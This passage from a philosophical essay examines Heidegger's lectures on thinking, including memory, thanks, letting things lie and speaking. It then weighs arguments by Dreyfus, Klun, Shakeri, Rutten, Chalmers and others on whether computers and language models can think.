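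The claim also fits badly with other parts of the lectures. Marder, in *The Philosopher's Plant*, finds a "radical trans-human egalitarianism" in the scene with the tree. If that reading is right, Heidegger lets a tree meet us face to face some twenty-five pages after denying that apes have hands. Derrida notices that Heidegger ranked writing as a whole low, as his remarks on why Socrates wrote nothing show, even though he had praised handwriting over the typewriter in a wartime course. The low ranking is odd for someone who calls thinking a work of the hand.

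### Thinking as memory and thanks

In Part Two Heidegger traces the related German words for thinking, thanks and memory (*Denken*, *Dank* and *Gedächtnis*) to an old word, *Gedanc*, for which the translators use the Old English *thanc*. He takes it to mean the heart's gathering of everything that concerns us (p. 144). Memory in this sense means staying with what matters to us, whether past, present or still to come, and not only retaining the past (p. 140). He adds that we need not constantly represent what matters to us. For example, a woman whose father is ill has him in mind all day, even while she is adding up invoices.

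Heidegger links thinking to thanks by arguing that we did not give ourselves the ability to think, so we owe thanks for it. The fitting way to give thanks is to think, rather than to repay one gift with another (pp. 142–143). In the same way, a child who has received a violin thanks the giver best by playing it. But the child can thank a person, while the giver in Heidegger's account is what is most thought-provoking, which is not a person (p. 145). A religious reader may take the giver to be God, while a reader who believes that the human mind evolved may feel lucky rather than grateful.

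Heidegger concedes that the connection between the words "thinking," "thanks" and "memory" may look superficial and contrived (p. 139). He also leaves open whether thanks and memory derive their nature from thinking or the reverse (p. 141). Even so, thinking understood as thanks clearly differs from representation, because someone who gives thanks acknowledges something that was already there, while a subject who represents an object puts it where the subject wants it.

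### Letting things lie before us

In the last lectures, Heidegger looks for the same attitude in a saying of Parmenides. In a conventional translation, Parmenides says that it is necessary to say and think that being is. Heidegger admits that this is correct according to the dictionary, but objects that it presupposes a finished notion of thinking, when the saying was only leading up to one (pp. 196–197). He translates *legein*, usually "to say", as letting something lie before us, and *noein*, usually "to think", as taking it to heart. Neither verb means thinking by itself, and he finds the basic character of thinking in the two together (p. 211).

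In Heidegger's translation, we are to let "beings in being" lie before us and take them to heart. The Greek participle *eon* has a double meaning, which he explains with the word "blossoming" (p. 220). "Blossoming" can refer to something in bloom, such as a rose, or to its act of blooming. "Being" can likewise refer to a thing that is or to its being. For the Greeks, he says, a standing tree lies before us just as much as a felled one (p. 200). The translation therefore connects to his earlier example of the tree in the meadow, which he asked his students to let stand, for once, where it stands (p. 44). Taking the tree to heart would mean attending to the fact that it is, without making it into anything else.

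The weakest part is the etymology. Heidegger says that *legein* is the same word as the Latin *legere* and the German *legen*, "to lay" (p. 198). Historical linguists agree that the Greek and Latin verbs are related, but they generally derive them from a root meaning "to gather" and the German verb from a different root meaning "to lie." Heidegger could rely instead on gathering, which he also emphasizes (p. 208), but gathering apples is much more like grasping them than like letting them lie.

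Heidegger says that thinking does not bring knowledge as the sciences do, produce usable practical wisdom, solve the riddles of the universe or directly give us the power to act, and that people who demand these things of it overrate and overtax it (p. 159). He accepts that daily life and the sciences have to rely on views and opinions (p. 32). But near the end of the course he insists that it is not enough to live among one's own representations, because they are full of concepts that one has adopted blindly and never re-examined (p. 231). He tells his students that each of them has to find out alone how to think well. If they do not, he would advise them to burn their lecture notes, however precise, "and the sooner the better" (p. 158).

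## The lectures in debates over whether machines can think

Near the end of the course, on page 238, Heidegger says that Western logic has finally become symbolic logic, which has since produced the electronic brain, as newspapers then called the computer. He is concerned that this machine helps to fit human beings into the technological way of understanding things, and does not ask whether it thinks. Alan Turing had published his paper on whether machines can think in 1950, a year before the course began, but Heidegger does not discuss it. Readers who want his answer to Turing's question have to construct it from what he says about thinking.

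In a later essay, written in 1957 about the poet Johann Peter Hebel, Heidegger discussed the "language machine", a device that processes language rather than merely recording speech. He wrote that people still believe they are its masters, but that the machine may take charge of language and so master the human being. In a 1965 lecture, translated as *On the Question Concerning the Determination of the Matter for Thinking* (2010), he said that philosophy was breaking up into separate sciences, such as psychology and sociology, and that cybernetics was uniting them again. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It describes a thermostat and a person reaching for a glass in the same terms, since both correct themselves by feedback. Heidegger thought that cybernetics required every science to present its subject as a matter of steering and information.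 In both works he warned about what may happen to language and the sciences, but he did not argue that a machine cannot think.

### Dreyfus and *Being and Time*

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known use of Heidegger against artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which attacked the AI research of his day. His argument does not come from the 1951–52 lectures. Klun (2024), in *Kaj pomeni misliti?*, traces it to the analysis of everyday existence in *Being and Time* and to Maurice Merleau-Ponty's work on the body. Programmers at the time tried to give computers common sense by writing down facts and rules for applying them. Dreyfus thought that people mostly get by without such rules. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* recounts his example of giving a present. Someone who has grown up in a culture knows what to give and when through skill rather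 than a stock of facts about gifts. If a programmer tries to replace the skill with rules, the program will need further rules for when to apply each one, and so on without end. Dreyfus concluded that a computer could be intelligent only if it had a body and a place in the world.

Dreyfus's main target was the method of programming computers with explicit rules. When researchers turned to neural networks, which learn from examples, he saw them as evidence against the picture of the mind he had been attacking. His argument helps explain why rule-based programs failed outside narrow tests, but it is a poor guide to today's language models, because nobody writes down the rules that determine their output.

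### The argument from calculation

The lectures suggest a different argument, which does not depend on how a programmer builds the machine. It combines what Heidegger says about representation with the idea of calculative thinking from his 1955 speech:

1. Whatever a computer does is calculating or representing.
2. Thinking is neither calculating nor representing.
3. So computers do not think.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Klun comes close to this argument in an article that borrows Heidegger's title, though he says early on that he will rely mainly on *Being and Time*. He describes artificial intelligence as the latest stage of calculative thinking. He argues that AI researchers lay a mathematical model under thinking, much as Descartes laid a grid of coordinates under space so that any position could be given in numbers. But he says thinking is a way in which a human being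 exists, and that we know it from the inside. He grants that people often cannot tell a computer's answers from a person's, but argues that ChatGPT puts one probable word after another with nothing in mind. He adds that ChatGPT works with zeros, and that no zero stands for the absence someone faces when their wife has died.

The example of grief shows how much a loss can matter to someone. But a full description of the widower's brain would not contain his loss either, and Klun does not conclude that the widower has nothing in mind. He anticipates this naturalist objection and asks whether we should trust our own experience of thinking less than the third-person methods of science. That is a reasonable defence of human thinking, but it provides no evidence about machines, because a person's experience of thinking is evidence only about that person. There is also some evidence against the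 claim that a model's processing extends no further than the next word. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of their models, when writing a rhyming couplet, picked out possible rhymes before beginning the second line.

Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, makes the case from the mathematics of current systems and draws on *Being and Time* and Heidegger's later essays on technology. A language model scores how much each earlier word matters to the one it is working on, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, so more weight for one word means less for the others. Shakeri argues that things can therefore matter to the model only as quantities on a common scale, and that more sophisticated methods only improve the calculation. An engineer can make a system report that it is 60 per cent confident, or require it to treat two groups of people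 equally, but fairness then becomes one more number to balance against accuracy.

Shakeri adds that a machine has no care, Heidegger's word in *Being and Time* for the way our own lives matter to us, because it cannot die. Shakeri's example is a hospital program that cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients. A person running such a scheme might become uneasy and ask whether costs were the right thing to minimise, but the program cannot. This was true of older systems with a single fixed objective. But a current language model asked to design such a scheme will often object, giving roughly the reasons an uneasy administrator would give. Shakeri can reply that the objection is also a product of calculation, but that would replace the claim that machines cannot question their goals with the claim that their questioning does not count.

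Repin (2025), in *Большие языковые модели и концепция языка М. Хайдеггера*, reaches a similar verdict using Heidegger's example of the hammer. A language model can use the word "hammer" but takes no part in hammering. That is true of most language models, and also of a historian who writes about medieval carpentry without ever having built anything, although the historian has at least handled other tools.

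### Two senses of "calculate"

The argument from calculation works only if "calculating" means the same thing in both premises. Engineers use the word to mean arithmetic, and in this sense a computer does only calculate, since everything it does comes down to operations on numbers. But then the argument also needs the claim that no thinking could consist of such operations, and Heidegger never argued for that. He used "calculative thinking" to mean planning for results, which doesn't require numbers.

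To calculate, in Heidegger's sense, is to reckon with things for the sake of results. The claim that computers only calculate in this sense lacks support, because a machine's arithmetic does not show that it reckons in this way, let alone that it can do nothing else. Representation in Heidegger's sense requires a subject. Anyone who says that computers represent things in this sense has therefore granted that they are subjects, something most of his followers would not want to grant. In the passage about the tree in bloom, Heidegger also objected to describing a person only by brain currents, so it would be odd for his followers to insist that a machine is nothing more than its arithmetic.

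If we set these objections aside and accept both premises, most of what people do with their minds also fails to be thinking. An accountant who closes the books is calculating, and so is a doctor who works through the possible causes of a fever. Heidegger accepts this consequence, including for himself. The argument therefore classes people with computers as not thinking for most of the working day.

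A defender can answer that human beings at least have the possibility of thinking (Heidegger says so on page 3), while machines do not. This may be right, but it needs a separate argument. Calculating does not show that a computer lacks this possibility, because people calculate too, and Heidegger still grants that they have it.

### The unit distance conjecture

A recent result in mathematics illustrates the difficulty. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart, and how fast that maximum grows as we add more points. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into a rhombus whose short diagonal is also one unit long gives five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture,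 and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

If a person had found this proof, people would say it took a great deal of thinking, in the ordinary sense of the word. There seems little reason to describe the model's work differently just because a machine did it. But the proof does not show whether the model thinks in Heidegger's sense. He said that science does not think, and by that standard neither the model nor the nine people who checked its work were thinking, at least while they were doing mathematics.

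Some of this immunity to results is harmless. If we say that courage is not a matter of strength, we do not have to reconsider whenever someone lifts a heavier weight. Heidegger also set his standard long before there were any such results, unlike people who said that no computer would ever play chess well and then decided, once one did, that chess takes no intelligence. Dreyfus's claims were easier to test, because he said what computers could not do and engineers could try to prove him wrong.

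The immunity becomes a fault if nothing a machine did could ever count as thinking. If the model had finished its proof and then, without a prompt, begun to ask what a point is and whether points would exist if nobody had thought of them, it would have been asking questions that Heidegger says mathematicians cannot settle by mathematics. A follower of his could still say that the model was only rearranging sentences from philosophy books. But philosophy students do that too, and Heidegger gave his own students no way to tell which of them were thinking. Without one, we have no more reason to accept the verdict that the machine is not thinking than the opposite verdict.

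### Speaking and thinking

Heidegger's best chance of separating people from machines is his account of language. On page 16 he claims that people think only when they speak, and "not the other way around, as metaphysics still believes". He rejects the view that we first have thoughts and then find words for them. If he is right that language comes first, engineers who built their systems out of language may seem to have begun in the right place.

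Heidegger's claim that there is no thinking without speaking does not show that a machine that produces language is thinking, because it leaves open whether there can be speaking without thinking. He also does not equate speaking with producing sentences. In the same passage he says that a person can speak by being silent, as a friend might who comes to a funeral and says nothing. A language model that nobody has prompted is not silent in this sense, although it produces no words.

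In the ordinary sense of thinking, the claim that thinking requires language is probably false. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess. Heidegger could answer that they have lived in language since childhood, and that arithmetic is not what he means by thinking.

The philosopher Emanuel Rutten applies Heidegger's view of language to AI in a short post, *Large language models and the human mind* (2023). Heidegger held that genuine thinking means listening to what language has to say. Rutten thinks language models rest on an "ontic reduction" of this thesis, which turns a claim about being into a claim about things, in this case pieces of text for a machine to process. He sees the same reduction in the use of past data. Heidegger thought that we think by remembering what tradition hands down, and engineers have turned the tradition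 into a dataset. Rutten warns that relying on such systems could close the human mind, because the mind is open to wholly new possibilities while the models use past patterns to produce similar ones.

The comparison is illuminating, but calling something a reduction does not show what it leaves out. Physicists reduced heat to the motion of molecules, which helped us understand heat better. The contrast between new possibilities and old patterns is easier to test, and it has become less convincing. Mathematicians had studied the unit distance problem for eighty years without disproving the conjecture, so the model can hardly have copied the disproof from them.

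### Turning the question on ourselves

Thomson's use of the lectures does not depend on whether machines can think. He reads Heidegger's claim that we are still not thinking as addressed to people entering an age of artificial intelligence, and he asks how technology is changing their relation to the world and to themselves. He borrows a distinction from Heidegger's early work between fear, which has an object, such as an approaching bear, and anxiety, which has none and shows us that we no longer feel at home in our world. Thomson asks whether our anxiety about technology might reveal something in the same way.

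Applied to people, the lectures suggest that if we model our own thought on computation, we will misunderstand thinking, whatever our machines can do. Klun says this explicitly. He believes people are so impressed by intelligent machines that they have begun to judge themselves by machine standards, and he points to schools that treat calculative thinking as the model of real knowledge. Components describes the reasoning behind this attitude, which is that because neural networks can match people at mathematics and programming, people must be mathematics and code as well. Dreyfus had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from neural networks.

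That reasoning is bad because two things can produce the same result in different ways, but the view it supports could still be true. A psychologist who models how people recognise faces as a computation may have the right model. She would be wrong only if she concluded that nothing else happens when we recognise a friend. This version of Heidegger's claim is more plausible than the argument from calculation, and we can investigate it. For instance, we could find out whether pupils who only take tests that a machine can mark come to believe that thinking consists in getting the answer that will be marked correct.

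### The debate in the ordinary sense of "thinking"

Analytic philosophers have also asked whether language models think, but they use "think" in roughly its ordinary sense. For them, thinking includes having beliefs and moving from one to another, so they start from what Heidegger would call representation.

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that language models do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) restate their argument in *How LLMs Might Think*. If language models think, they are rational, meaning that most of their inferences are correct. But if they think, they are also not rational, so they do not think. The reason given for the second premise is that a language model learns which words tend to follow which, so its beliefs, if it had any, would be about words. It would be a mistake to infer that rain makes the streets wet from the fact that "wet" often comes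 after "rain". This reasoning seems too hasty, because facts about words can be evidence about the world. A historian, for example, can learn about a failed harvest from how often merchants mention the price of bread.

Gottlieb and colleagues object to the other premise. A pupil who makes a bad inference in a mathematics test has still made an inference, and making inferences is thinking. So if language models were irrational, they would still be thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues propose instead that language models may be neither rational nor irrational, because they only associate. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, may feel ill at the smell of it for years, even after learning that the fish itself was fine but somebody had poisoned it. An association breaks when someone repeatedly meets one thing without the other, or comes to link that thing with something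 pleasant or unpleasant, but not when they are given reasons.

They then ask how people change what a language model does. If engineers train a model further on text in which "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", the link between the two words weakens. If raters give rude answers low scores, the model stops giving rude answers. In both cases, they argue, the change works as it does with the fish, and no reasons are involved. They conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association.

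When a user points out a mistake in a model's proof and the model corrects it, the model seems to be responding to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that this is rational influence, but they admit that conversation is especially tricky to classify. Long proofs raise a similar problem for them, because each step has to follow from earlier ones and a string of associations would soon go wrong. They can reply that a system may contain inferences without making any itself. Our visual system works out how far away things are, but we do not infer the distance when we look. In the case of the unit distance proof, this would mean that some part of the model made the inferences but the model as a whole did not, which is difficult to believe because the model wrote out the proof.

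Other critics say that language models cannot think because they have no senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that thought does not require senses, though he does not claim that language models think. He discusses the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching, and held that the man would still know that he exists. Since this man still has senses, Chalmers also imagines a system with none. It might begin by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He sees no good reason to think such a system impossible, and he finds that none of the several theories he examines that tie thought to the body or the environment rules it out.

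Chalmers makes his case with a being that does only mathematics and has never stood in front of a tree. This counts against the claim that intelligence always requires a body, at least for arithmetic. It would not have troubled Heidegger, who would have said that such a being had not begun to think.
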